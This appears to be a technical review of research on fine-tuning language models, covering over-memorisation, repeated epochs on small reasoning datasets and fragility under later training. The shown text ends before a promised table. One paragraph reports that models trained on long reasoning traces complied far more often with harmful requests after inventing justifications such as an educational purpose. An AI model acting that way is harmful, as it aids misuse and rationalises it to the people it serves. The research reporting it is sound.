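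Another test is to sample many answers from the model at temperature 1. The share with the right final result estimates the total probability of all correct solutions, however they are worded. If the model solves a problem in 90 of 100 attempts, the loss on the final result is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, even if the reference solution is extremely improbable. This loss would rise if the model became more confident in a wrong result, but would stay roughly the same if it only narrowed its choice of wording.

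### Rising perplexity in reasoning tasks

Ruan and colleagues have studied this divergence in the most detail, and named it over-memorisation. They mainly trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA, which is built from the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH. They used LoRA with five learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, usually for 10 epochs, and tested on both unseen MetaMathQA problems and the GSM8K test set.

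At the lowest learning rate, the model had not memorised its training data even after 10 epochs. At the higher rates, test perplexity fell and then rose, while test accuracy stayed stable. The rise was larger on GSM8K than on unseen MetaMathQA problems, whose wording is closer to the training data. A lower rate delayed the rise but did not prevent it. In a run on 10,000 examples at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, test perplexity reached 16 after 20 epochs, but the model still solved more than 70% of the GSM8K problems.

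The unsolved problems alone can hardly explain a figure as high as 16. If 16 is the exponential of the average loss, that loss is 2.77 per token. Even if the model had no loss on the solved problems, its loss on the rest would have to exceed 9 per token, which means it gave the tokens of those solutions an average probability below 1 in 8,000. The model must also have assigned low probability to many reference solutions for problems it could solve.

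Ruan and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with full fine-tuning and several LoRA variants, on datasets of 5,000 to 100,000 examples. Perplexity rose higher with full fine-tuning than with the LoRA variants, and applying LoRA to more weight matrices also raised it. The best learning rate fell from 2 × 10⁻⁴ for 5,000 examples to 2 × 10⁻⁵ for 100,000. With the number of epochs fixed, the larger dataset provides many more updates, so each one can be smaller.

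They then tried other tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. For science questions, they trained it on 300 examples from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and tested it on the rest. For programming, they trained it on 10,000 examples from CodeFeedback and tested it on the 164 problems in HumanEval.

| Epoch | GPQA perplexity | GPQA accuracy | HumanEval perplexity | HumanEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
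| 0 | 4.80 | 5.4% | 1.66 | 37.8% |
| 2 | 4.51 | 21.6% | 1.82 | 47.0% |
| 4 | 7.47 | 22.3% | 2.13 | 48.2% |
| 6 | 14.77 | 25.0% | 2.58 | 50.6% |
| 8 | 30.08 | 23.0% | 3.26 | 48.2% |
| 10 | 40.53 | 25.0% | 4.08 | 50.6% |

The HumanEval result is more convincing. Perplexity rose at every listed checkpoint, from 1.66 to 4.08, while accuracy improved by almost 13 percentage points. Most of the gain came in the first two epochs, and later changes in accuracy amount to only a few problems.

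The GPQA result is weaker evidence than it looks. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy. The untrained model's 5.4% suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form. Fine-tuning probably taught it the form. Accuracy then stayed near chance, so it had little room to fall even if the model lost scientific knowledge.

The gain is clearer in open-ended writing. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10,000 general instructions and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a reference model. After one epoch, perplexity was at its lowest, 2.90, and the length-adjusted win rate was 5.9%. By epoch 6, perplexity had risen to 6.67 and the win rate to 11.6%. After that, the win rate stayed between 10% and 11%, although perplexity reached 21.9.

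The tokens with high perplexity were largely the same before and after over-memorisation, but their perplexity became much higher. This fits a model first learning one acceptable path and then continuing to lower the probability of the alternatives. It also fits the model becoming more confident, since multiplying the differences between its scores would make already unlikely tokens much less likely.

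### What stable accuracy can hide

The test perplexity of Ruan and colleagues' Llama model was about 4.5 times as high after 10 epochs as after 3. Its GSM8K score held up, but it did slightly worse on less familiar tests. The largest drop was on the science questions in MMLU, from 17.9% to 12.0%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so this drop may reflect badly formed answers more than weaker reasoning.

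A separate comparison of checkpoints gives better evidence of damage. With LoRA, the average score on less familiar tests peaked at 71.3% after one epoch and had fallen to 67.9% by epoch 9, when the combined GSM8K and MATH score was highest. These averages are higher than those in the first comparison, apparently because they exclude the MMLU questions.

The 10-epoch model was also more sensitive to the prompt. Ruan and colleagues added short, neutral introductions to the GSM8K questions, such as a statement that the problem would be solved step by step. Accuracy fell from 75.6% to an average of 74.1% for the 3-epoch model and from 76.4% to 72.4% for the 10-epoch model. The 10-epoch model scored slightly lower than the 3-epoch model with all four introductions, by 1.1 to 2.0 points, although it had scored higher on the original questions.

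Its answers were also less varied, with a measure of lexical variety falling from 47.7 to 37.7 and a measure of variety in meaning from 9.1 to 6.6. Variety matters when a model gets several attempts at a problem. With three or more attempts, the later model was less likely to produce any correct solution, and it also did worse when a separate model picked the best attempt. Raising the sampling temperature as high as 2.0 did not close the gap in that second measure, so the loss of variety was more than an increase in confidence that one temperature setting could undo.

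Calibration worsened, with expected calibration error rising from 0.145 to 0.204. After 10 epochs, the model's confidence was above 0.9 for most answers. Ruan and colleagues defined confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. This is only a rough guide to how likely the final result is to be right, because a model can assign high probability to the phrasing of an answer and low probability to its arithmetic.

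Longer training also made it easier to identify the training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell from a model's predictions whether an example was in its training set. Ruan and colleagues tested this with 500 training examples and 500 unseen ones. The score of the simplest attack, which uses only the loss, rose from 58.5% to 72.2%, where 50% means guessing and 100% means perfect separation. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the attack detected 12.0% of the training examples after 3 epochs and 22.4% after 10. This is a privacy risk when the fine-tuning data is confidential, even if the model never outputs that data.

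### Two remedies for over-memorisation

Ruan and colleagues tested two ways to keep the benefits of longer training while reducing these side effects. One is to merge checkpoints. If Δ₃ and Δ₁₀ are the changes to the weights after 3 and 10 epochs, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_3 + \Delta_{10})$$

Merging averages the two models and needs no further training. The merged model scored 78.5% on GSM8K, better than either checkpoint. On less familiar tests it averaged 61.4%, compared with 60.2% after 3 epochs and 58.1% after 10.

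The other remedy changes the loss so that tokens the model already predicts well count for less:

$$L_{\text{MAR}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-p_t\bigr)\log p_t$$

Here *p*ₜ is the probability of the reference token at position *t*. A token with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, while one with a probability of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.8. Training therefore does much less to push confident predictions towards near certainty. After 10 epochs, test perplexity was less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning, and GSM8K accuracy was the same, at 76.4%.

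With this loss, the average on less familiar tests rose from 60.2% after 3 epochs to 60.9% after 10. The whole increase came from the MMLU science questions, and the average over the other five tests did not change. This shows that reweighting prevented a decline, but not that longer training improved generalisation. The model made by merging the reweighted checkpoints had the best average on less familiar tests, 62.5%, but it scored 77.1% on GSM8K, lower than the ordinary merged model.

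### Right and wrong options after the loss turns up

Researchers can use multiple-choice tests to see how the probabilities of wrong answers change when loss rises. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pretrained an ordinary next-token model with 1 billion weights from scratch on 1.5 billion unique tokens for 64 epochs. At each checkpoint, they measured the negative log-probability of the correct option and the average negative log-probability of the wrong ones.

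After the held-out loss began to rise, both the correct and the wrong options became less probable. The wrong ones lost probability faster, so the correct option's lead over them kept growing. Scores could therefore keep improving on benchmarks where the most probable option counts as the model's answer, because those scores depend only on the lead. For example, if the negative log-probability of the correct option rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while that of a wrong one rises from 2.2 to 3.2, the loss on the correct option gets worse, but its lead grows from 0.2 to 0.7.

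Ni and colleagues saw the gap widen whether or not the pretraining text resembled the benchmarks. They suggest that the model becomes overconfident about particular stretches of text, and that when it writes freely, much of this overconfidence is about tokens that matter little to the result. This explanation is plausible, but they measured only multiple-choice options, and they did so during pretraining, where the model reads far more varied text than in a typical fine-tuning run.

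### When accuracy does fall

Accuracy falls when memorisation changes which answer the model ranks first, not just how probable that answer is. This is more likely on unfamiliar problems, where the right answer may start with only a small lead. *EvoLM* (2025) reports a test of this with a model of 1 billion weights, fine-tuned on 100,000 examples for 1 to 32 epochs. Scores on tasks similar to the training data rose steadily and levelled off at around eight epochs. On other tasks, heavy fine-tuning did not reliably help and could lower scores.

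Training on a dataset's answers can also be worse for a model than training on its own. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Qwen3-4B solved 92.5% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning and only 83.1% after training on the dataset's original solutions. After training on solutions it had written itself, it solved 94.6%. The problems were the same, so the difference probably comes from the solutions. The original ones are much shorter than the reasoning such models normally write.

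Accuracy can also fall when a model has too little unique data for its size. When Ni and colleagues pretrained next-token models on 1 billion unique tokens for 96 epochs, the models with 8 billion weights did worse on the benchmarks than those with 1 billion weights. Kopiczko and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B also lost accuracy during fine-tuning when they repeated a very small dataset too many times.

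Repetition can cause overfitting even within a single epoch. To train InstructGPT's reward model, OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers to each prompt and turned every ranking into pairs. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in one pass. Processing all the pairs from a prompt in the same update greatly improved held-out loss and accuracy together.

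### Why loss still ranks similar runs

Held-out loss remains useful for comparing runs that differ only in settings such as learning rate and batch size. Across runs that shared a model, dataset and fine-tuning method, O'Neill and colleagues found rank correlations of −0.38 to −0.88 between held-out loss and graded answer quality, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always goes with a higher grade. The relationship did not carry over from one model family to another.

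Loss is a better guide when comparing runs of the same length than when comparing short runs with long ones. The runs in the study's main comparison of learning rates and batch sizes last one epoch, so they have little chance to become overconfident through repetition. They also start from the same model and learn from the same answers. Differences in their loss therefore mostly reflect how much they have learned. Between one epoch and eight, changes in confidence and wording also affect the loss. Loss is also harder to compare between model families, because their usual wording differs from the start and they divide text into tokens differently, which affects the average loss per token.

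How well held-out loss tracks accuracy also depends on the held-out text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compared rankings of models by loss during pretraining with rankings by average benchmark score. Agreement was 42% when the loss came from held-out training documents, but 87% to 94% when it came from web pages, benchmark data or code chosen for their relevance. For fine-tuning, this suggests measuring loss on answers that resemble the ones the model should write. Even then, a rise in loss between epochs may not mean the model has lost ability, so the answers it generates need checking too.

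## When does repeating a small dataset beat training once on a larger one?

Repeating a small dataset most clearly beats training once on a larger one when the examples are long worked solutions, the pretrained model already has much of the skill, and the number of updates is fixed. Under these conditions, many passes over a few hundred or a few thousand examples can give more than twice the accuracy of one pass over about 50,000. Much of the difference arises because the model trained with repetition finishes its answers more often. A larger dataset still usually gives better results if the model makes several passes over it too.

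### Passes and examples at a fixed update budget

The main evidence comes from a February 2026 study by Kopiczko and colleagues. They fine-tuned the base versions of Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which have had no instruction training. The examples came from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and covered mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general conversation. The answers contained long chain-of-thought reasoning, up to thousands of tokens, before the result. The researchers left out any example longer than 10,000 tokens.

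Kopiczko and colleagues drew nine training sets, doubling in size from 200 to 51,200 examples, with each set contained in the next. They trained on these for 1 to 256 epochs, up to a limit of 51,200 updates. With a batch size of one, one pass over 51,200 examples takes as many updates as 16 passes over 3,200 or 128 passes over 400. Each combination of set size and epoch count was a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule. They chose the learning rate in single-pass runs on the largest set, which should have favoured the single pass.

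The three tests were GPQA and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The table shows the average accuracy across them for runs of 51,200 updates.

| Epochs | Unique examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
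| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% | 34.4% | 18.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Sixteen passes over 3,200 examples beat one pass over 51,200 for every model on every test. Olmo3-7B scored 42.3% on AIME 2024 rather than 17.7%, and Qwen3-8B scored 51.0% on GPQA rather than 21.6%. The models also solved a wider range of problems. Given 16 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, Olmo3-7B solved 46.7% of them at least once after the single pass and 80.0% after 16 passes. AIME is a small test and each combination had only one run, so differences of a few points mean little, but gains of about 20 points in two of the models and 17 in the third are too large to be chance.

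### Memorisation as a stopping signal

To see when repetition stops helping, Kopiczko and colleagues measured how often a model's most probable next token was correct on 200 of its training examples. This token accuracy depended mainly on the number of epochs. After 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B predicted nearly every training token correctly, whether it had trained on 200 examples or 3,200.

The model's accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the same time as its token accuracy. Accuracy on new problems was 36.5% after 8 epochs, when token accuracy was 92.2%, and 38.5% after 16, when token accuracy was 98.0%. From 32 epochs on, token accuracy was 100% and accuracy on new problems hardly changed. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore recommend adding epochs until token accuracy is close to 100%, then stopping.

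The rule works less well for the Qwen models. Qwen3-4B did best after 8 epochs, when token accuracy was 96.1%. By 16 epochs it had memorised 99.9% of the tokens, and its score had fallen by more than three points. Qwen3-8B peaked at 16 epochs and was seven points lower at 128. The shrinking number of unique examples may have contributed to both declines.

Kopiczko and colleagues compared repeated training on 200 examples with single passes over larger sets, using the same number of updates. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell less with repetition. This result doesn't depend on whether the model finishes its answers, because the scores were based on the probabilities it gave to the answer options.

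### Weak teachers and wrong answers

Kopiczko and colleagues next asked whether the quality of the examples matters. They trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions written by either Qwen3-0.6B or the much stronger Qwen3-8B. The table gives average accuracy on the same three tests.

| Updates | Epochs | Unique examples | 0.6B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 1 | 6,400 | 2.2% | 10.6% |
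| 6,400 | 16 | 400 | 20.6% | 26.1% |
| 25,600 | 1 | 25,600 | 3.8% | 13.3% |
| 25,600 | 4 | 6,400 | 6.5% | 24.1% |
| 25,600 | 16 | 1,600 | 20.8% | 35.5% |

Repetition helped with both teachers, even when it used less computation. Training for 32 passes over 200 solutions from the 8B teacher gave a score of 24.5%, nearly twice that of a single pass over 25,600 solutions, with a quarter as many updates.

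At 16 epochs, increasing the dataset from 400 to 1,600 examples raised accuracy by more than nine points with the stronger 8B teacher but barely raised it with the 0.6B teacher. The larger set also gave the model four times as many updates, so the improvement isn't due to the greater variety of examples alone.

Whether the training solutions had correct final answers mattered little. Kopiczko and colleagues divided the 8B teacher's solutions into those with right and wrong final answers, and trained a model on each kind for 16 epochs over 400 examples. The model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4% for the model trained on right ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest the wrong solutions come from harder problems, which may be more useful to practise on. A solution with a wrong final answer can also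 contain many sound steps.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports a similar benefit from wrong solutions. Supervised fine-tuning transferred to general reasoning much better when the dataset contained as many correct solutions as the model had produced during reinforcement learning on the same questions. Adding the solutions with wrong final answers improved transfer further. Several different solutions to one problem also keep a model from settling on a single wording, although a larger collection can also mean more training.

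### Learning to finish an answer

Models in the main experiment could write up to 30,000 tokens per answer, three times the length of the longest training example. According to Kopiczko and colleagues, models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers within this limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer has no final result, so it counts as wrong.

A breakdown of Olmo3-7B's answers to GPQA, again at 51,200 updates, shows roughly how much this matters. The overall scores are somewhat higher than in the main results, but the pattern is the same.

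| Epochs | Finished answers | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy tripled, but accuracy among finished answers barely changed. If the single-pass model had finished 98.6% of its answers and got 43.0% of them right, it would have scored 42.4%, slightly more than the model trained for 16 epochs. On that assumption, finishing more answers accounts for the entire gain.

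That assumption is probably too generous, because the questions a model finishes are likely to be the easier ones. If the single-pass model had instead guessed among the four options whenever it failed to finish, it would have scored about 31%, and better reasoning would explain the remaining 9 of the 27 points. Finishing therefore probably accounts for at least two thirds of the gain on GPQA. The share could be different on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and guessing is almost useless.

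Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that models need to train on the same complete answers repeatedly before they learn to end a long chain of reasoning. The number of endings seen in training cannot be the cause, because every update trains on one complete answer, so each model sees the same number of endings at a fixed budget.

### Scores that dip before they recover

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues tracked what happens between the first pass over the data and later ones. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions generated by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with the right final answer. They trained for eight epochs in batches of 256, or 640 updates.

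The model first trained for a single epoch, as in earlier studies. It became much better at mathematics but gained little on programming and science questions and got worse at following instructions. Results like these had led other researchers to conclude that supervised fine-tuning makes models memorise rather than generalise.

In the eight-epoch run, scores on several of these other tasks fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than before fine-tuning. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, GPQA-Diamond from 44.1% to 63.3%, and IFEval from 64.2% to 68.9%. Ren and colleagues saw the same dip and recovery in several other models, and when they trained on programming solutions instead of mathematics.

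Answer length rose sharply early in training and then gradually fell, and the longest answers tended to have the lowest scores. At the early checkpoints, the model kept exploring unproductive paths. Later it checked its own work more often and reached better results in fewer tokens. This fits the low share of finished answers in Kopiczko and colleagues' single-pass runs. A model seems to learn to write long answers within the first pass, but it needs more passes to learn how to use that length.

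Other experiments have found the opposite order. In a 2025 study by Jin and colleagues, scores on other tasks first rose and then fell. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this result with the dip and recovery, and suggests that the choice of test tasks may explain the difference. A dip therefore doesn't guarantee a later recovery.

### Equal passes and equal updates

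Ren and colleagues also compared repetition with fresh data directly, in three runs of 640 updates each.

| Unique examples | Batch size | Epochs | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 20,000 | 256 | 8 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| about 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 63.4% |
| about 20,000 | 32 | 1 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% | 59.8% |

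With batches of 32, eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000 on eight of nine tests. The exception was HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises false statements. The advantage of repetition therefore also held with a larger model, larger batches and a different dataset.

The first two runs had the same number of epochs and updates, and the run with 20,000 examples did better on eight of the nine tests, by 3 to 6 points on those in the table. A more varied dataset is still better once each example gets enough passes.

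Keeping both epochs and updates equal in this comparison requires changing the batch size. The larger dataset used batches eight times as big, so the model processed eight times as many examples and averaged each update over more of them. Some of the larger dataset's advantage may therefore come from the extra computation and steadier updates rather than from more varied examples.

Ren and colleagues then tried to make the model overfit. They doubled the training on the 20,480 examples to 16 epochs, and with a decaying learning rate, scores on most tests held steady or kept improving. With a constant learning rate, some scores on tasks other than mathematics fell late in training. Scores fell broadly, even in mathematics, only when they both doubled the learning rate and held it constant, and answers then began to grow longer again. With long worked solutions, stopping too early therefore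 seems to be a more common mistake than training for too long, at least when the learning rate decays.

### What the examples contain

Repetition helps only if the examples contain something worth learning. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on four datasets of about 20,000 examples, using the same eight-epoch schedule.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
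| None (base model) | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with full reasoning | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Short human-written solutions | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with full reasoning | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

The mathematics solutions with and without the reasoning had the same problems and final explanations, and differed only in the exploration before those explanations. That exploration accounted for nearly all of the gain on AIME. Training on the short human-written solutions, which often skipped steps, made the model worse on all four tests, and extra passes recovered little or none of the loss.

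In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. This requires almost no mathematical knowledge, but it does take trial and error and checking. Training on Countdown nearly tripled the model's AIME score, so much of what the model learned must have been how to work through problems.

The effect depends on what the base model already knows. Training on Countdown raised the scores of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, by less than one point on each of the two mathematics tests. When Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the full mathematics solutions, the 14B model improved broadly and the 4B and 8B models improved less. The 1.7B model gained little or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long, apparently because it had copied the length of the solutions without the method.

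Safety did not recover along with the other scores. After training on the full reasoning, all three tested models complied much more often with harmful requests. In 67.3% of its responses to such requests, a model complied after generating a justification, such as that the purpose was educational. The figure was 31.0% after training without the reasoning and 6.3% for the base model.

### Chance patterns and the balance between layers

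Neither study explains why repetition works. In *Less Data, Faster Training* (May 2026), Liu, Goel and colleagues propose a mechanism based on small networks trained from scratch. They argue that chance patterns in a small sample change how fast different layers grow, and that this can speed up early learning.

One of their tasks is sparse parity. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1, and the right label *y* is the product of a few of them. The network has to find out which ones. For the mathematical analysis, they use two relevant numbers and a very simple network:

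$$f(x) = \frac{a}{2}\,(w\cdot x)^2 - 1$$

The weights *w* in the first layer select the inputs, and the single weight *a* in the second layer scales the result. The gradient for *w* is proportional to *a*, which starts close to zero. The first layer therefore learns very slowly until *a* has grown. At the start, the growth of *a* is proportional to

$$q = w^{\top}\hat{M}w, \qquad \hat{M} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} y_s\,x_s x_s^{\top}$$

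where *N* is the number of training examples. The matrix records how strongly the label goes together with each pair of inputs. Across all possible examples, only the relevant pair has any connection with the label. Because *w* starts out random, this pair contributes only about 1/*d* to *q*.

In a limited sample, the other pairs also match the label slightly more or less often than they should, by chance. Together they make *q* about 1/√*N*, which is larger than 1/*d* when *N* is below *d*². With 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, *q* is about 0.03 instead of 0.01, so *a* grows roughly three times as fast. These chance patterns contain no information about the rule, and help only because a larger *a* lets the first layer learn faster once training moves on to the full data.

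If this account is right, the labels in the small set shouldn't need to be correct. Liu and colleagues tested this by training networks first on a small set with random labels and then on a large set with correct ones. The first phase sped up learning about as much as a small set with correct labels did. When they adjusted the balance directly, by giving the layers different starting sizes or learning rates, the advantage of the small set shrank or disappeared.

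The effect does not depend on small batches. In one experiment, a network was trained on a parity task with 20 input bits, six of them relevant, and every update used the whole training set. The network learned the task in 1,500 updates with 16,384 examples, but needed more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each update on the smaller set also took much less computation, so learning the task from it took about 100 times less computation in total.

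It is uncertain whether any of this applies to fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues tested only synthetic tasks on small, mostly two-layer networks. Their networks started with untrained layers that were badly out of balance, whereas pretraining has already adjusted a language model's layers. The advantage of small datasets also shrank in wider networks, although it grew with depth and with harder tasks. Liu and colleagues do not expect to see it in much ordinary text, but suggest it may appear in structured tasks such as formal reasoning, and mention Kopiczko and colleagues' result as a possible example.

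The success of training on wrong solutions is weak support for the theory, even though it resembles the test with random labels. A wrong solution is still a coherent piece of reasoning with a proper ending, so the model can learn a lot from it. LoRA may match the theory more closely, because the matrix *B* normally starts at zero and *A* cannot learn until *B* has grown. A direct test would be to tune the learning rate separately for each layer of a language model and see whether a single pass over a large dataset catches up with repeated passes over a small one.

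### Why fresh data can still win

These results seem to conflict with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that fresh examples lower held-out loss while passes beyond about two raise it. Pretraining research also favours fresh data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) measured how much worse repeated data is than fresh data at equal computation, and found that the gap follows (*R* − 1)*N*/*U*, where *R* is the number of passes, *N* the size of the model and *U* the number of unique tokens. Lovelace and colleagues' penalty uses the same combination.

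The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. In Kopiczko and colleagues' runs, held-out loss also rose substantially with more epochs, even as accuracy on new problems improved. This difference in measures explains why repetition can do so little harm, but not why the single pass gave such poor accuracy.

The fixed budget explains that better. Models seem to need roughly 8 to 16 passes over long worked solutions, and a limit of 51,200 updates doesn't allow that many over the largest set. Adding fresh examples to a single pass compensates only slowly. With solutions from the 8B teacher, going from 6,400 examples to 25,600 in one pass raised accuracy by 2.7 points, while spending the same additional updates on three more passes over the original 6,400 raised it by 13.5. Even after many updates, the single-pass models had not fitted their examples well.

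Answer length also matters, since a model that gives short answers has little trouble finishing them. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) gives a counterexample from short programming tasks. On one of its two tests, held-out loss was lowest after two epochs, when the model solved 96.3% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts. After three epochs, it solved 95.5%. On the other test, the score fell from 88.4% to 87.2% over the same interval. These differences are small, and a score based on 100 attempts is especially sensitive to a loss of variety. Length can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT and LIMA kept improving after their held-out loss had begun to rise, even though their training answers didn't contain long reasoning.

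The amount of reasoning an answer shows may matter more than its length. *Zipping the Thought* (Matsutani, Minegishi et al., 2026) trained two 3B models to carry out chains of 8 to 24 arithmetic operations and tested them on chains of 32 to 104. It compared one pass over 384,000 examples with 64 passes over 6,000, which takes the same number of updates. Some training answers wrote out every operation and intermediate value, others combined two operations in each step, and a third kind left out half the operations.

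Fresh data gave a larger relative benefit for both kinds of shortened answer than for the full ones. When the answers combined operations, 64 passes over 6,000 examples still beat a single pass over the same set. When operations were missing, the additional passes made the models worse. Those models still did well on chains as short as the training ones, but their accuracy fell as the chains got longer. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised answers or become tied to a particular length. A solution that shows every step gives the model a procedure to learn, and repetition can reinforce it. If steps are missing, the model has to work them out, and more distinct examples make that easier.

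The last possible explanation, which Kopiczko and colleagues favour, is that repetition mainly draws out skills the model already has. This would explain why a few hundred examples are enough, why wrong solutions can work as well as right ones or better, and why a number game can improve a strong model's mathematics but not a weak one's. The survey also cites a 2025 study in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning.

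Repetition has worked less well for teaching new content. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught Qwen3-4B a new fact by repeating one statement. Increasing the number of updates from 24 to 192 did not make the model better at applying the fact or combining it with others. Training on 24 different prompts about the fact worked better for the same number of updates. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that repetition hindered learning mainly when the base model lacked the skill.

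More data can also keep improving results on complex practical tasks. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a model to fix software problems using demonstrations of complete, multi-step repairs. The model solved 6.2% of problems without this training and 57.8% when the dataset grew to 60,000 demonstrations, with little further gain beyond 48,000. The comparison varied only dataset size, so repeating a smaller set might have produced some of the same improvement.

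The most useful comparison for someone who already has a large dataset would include several passes over all of it, but that comparison is missing. Kopiczko and colleagues' limit of 51,200 updates ruled it out for their largest set, since 16 epochs would have taken 16 times as much computation. Ren and colleagues came closest with eight passes over 20,480 examples, which was the best of their three runs. Where good solutions are hard to obtain and computation is plentiful, it therefore makes sense to repeat the available examples first and collect more once accuracy stops improving.

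## What damage from repetition appears only when the model is trained again?

Repeating the same worked solutions can leave a model as accurate as one that saw each solution once, but much easier to disrupt with later training. In the main experiment on this effect, one pass of training on unrelated instructions lowered mathematics accuracy by about nine points, but only in the model trained on repeated solutions. The damage mostly depends on continuing to train the same LoRA adapter, and a few updates of reasoning training reverse nearly all of it. Models fine-tuned for many epochs also tend to gain less from later reinforcement learning, but there it is harder to separate the effect of repetition from that of longer training.

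### Repeated texts or few problems

The evidence that repetition helps with long reasoning tasks comes from tests run right after fine-tuning. Developers often train a model further after that, and so do people who adapt a released model. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (September 2026), Ely Sheikh of Aix-Marseille University tested the effects of this further training.

Sheikh fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. This taught the model no new mathematics, so any later difference had to come from how the solutions were presented during training. Sheikh trained three LoRA adapters, each for 140 updates with batches of 32, or 4,480 examples per adapter.

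| Model | Problems | Times each problem appeared | Times each solution appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 579 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Once-trained | 4,480 | 1 | 1 |
| Fresh-solution | 579 | 7.7 | about 1 |

The drilled model was trained on repeated texts and on far fewer problems than the once-trained model. The fresh-solution model separates the effects of these two differences. It was trained on the same problems as the drilled model, in the same order and equally often, but with a new correct solution each time. If having few problems caused the damage, the fresh-solution model would be damaged as much as the drilled model.

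Sheikh tested the models on 221 problems from MATH-500, with four attempts at each. Every response began with the marker that opens the model's reasoning block, so the model always reasoned before answering. All three models and the base model solved about 95% of the problems. Fine-tuning mainly changed how often the models reasoned unprompted. The base model reasoned unprompted in 39% of its answers, and the drilled and once-trained models did in all of theirs.

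### Training on unrelated data

Sheikh then continued training each adapter on data that doesn't teach mathematics. The most realistic test ran for one epoch on 8,544 everyday instructions at the original learning rate. Two stress tests lasted 20 updates but used three times that rate. One used the same kind of instructions, and the other used puzzles with bare answers, which train the model to answer without reasoning.

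| Model | Before | One epoch of instructions | Instruction stress test | Answer-only stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with a new adapter | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The fresh-solution model stayed within a point of the once-trained model in all three tests, so the damage came from repeating the texts. The drilled model also ended well below the base model, which means it lost reasoning ability it had before any fine-tuning.

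The damage appeared between three and eight passes. In the instruction stress test, drilled models lost about 1 point after 1.1 or 3.3 passes, 9.5 points after 5 and 36 points after 7.7. Two 2025 recipes that teach reasoning with a thousand solutions or fewer, s1 and LIMO, use 5 and 15 passes, but they train all the weights instead of an adapter, a case Sheikh did not test.

The learning rate of the later training mattered more than its length. When the later training used instructions at the original rate, the drilled model lost about 10 to 13 points more than the once-trained model, whether training lasted 20 updates or a full epoch. At three times that rate, it lost 36 points more than the once-trained model after 20 updates and 55 points more after 60.

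### Other runs and models

Sheikh repeated the experiment with new sets of problems, with solutions written by the stronger model gpt-oss-120b, and with two other models. The table shows how many more points the drilled model lost than the once-trained model.

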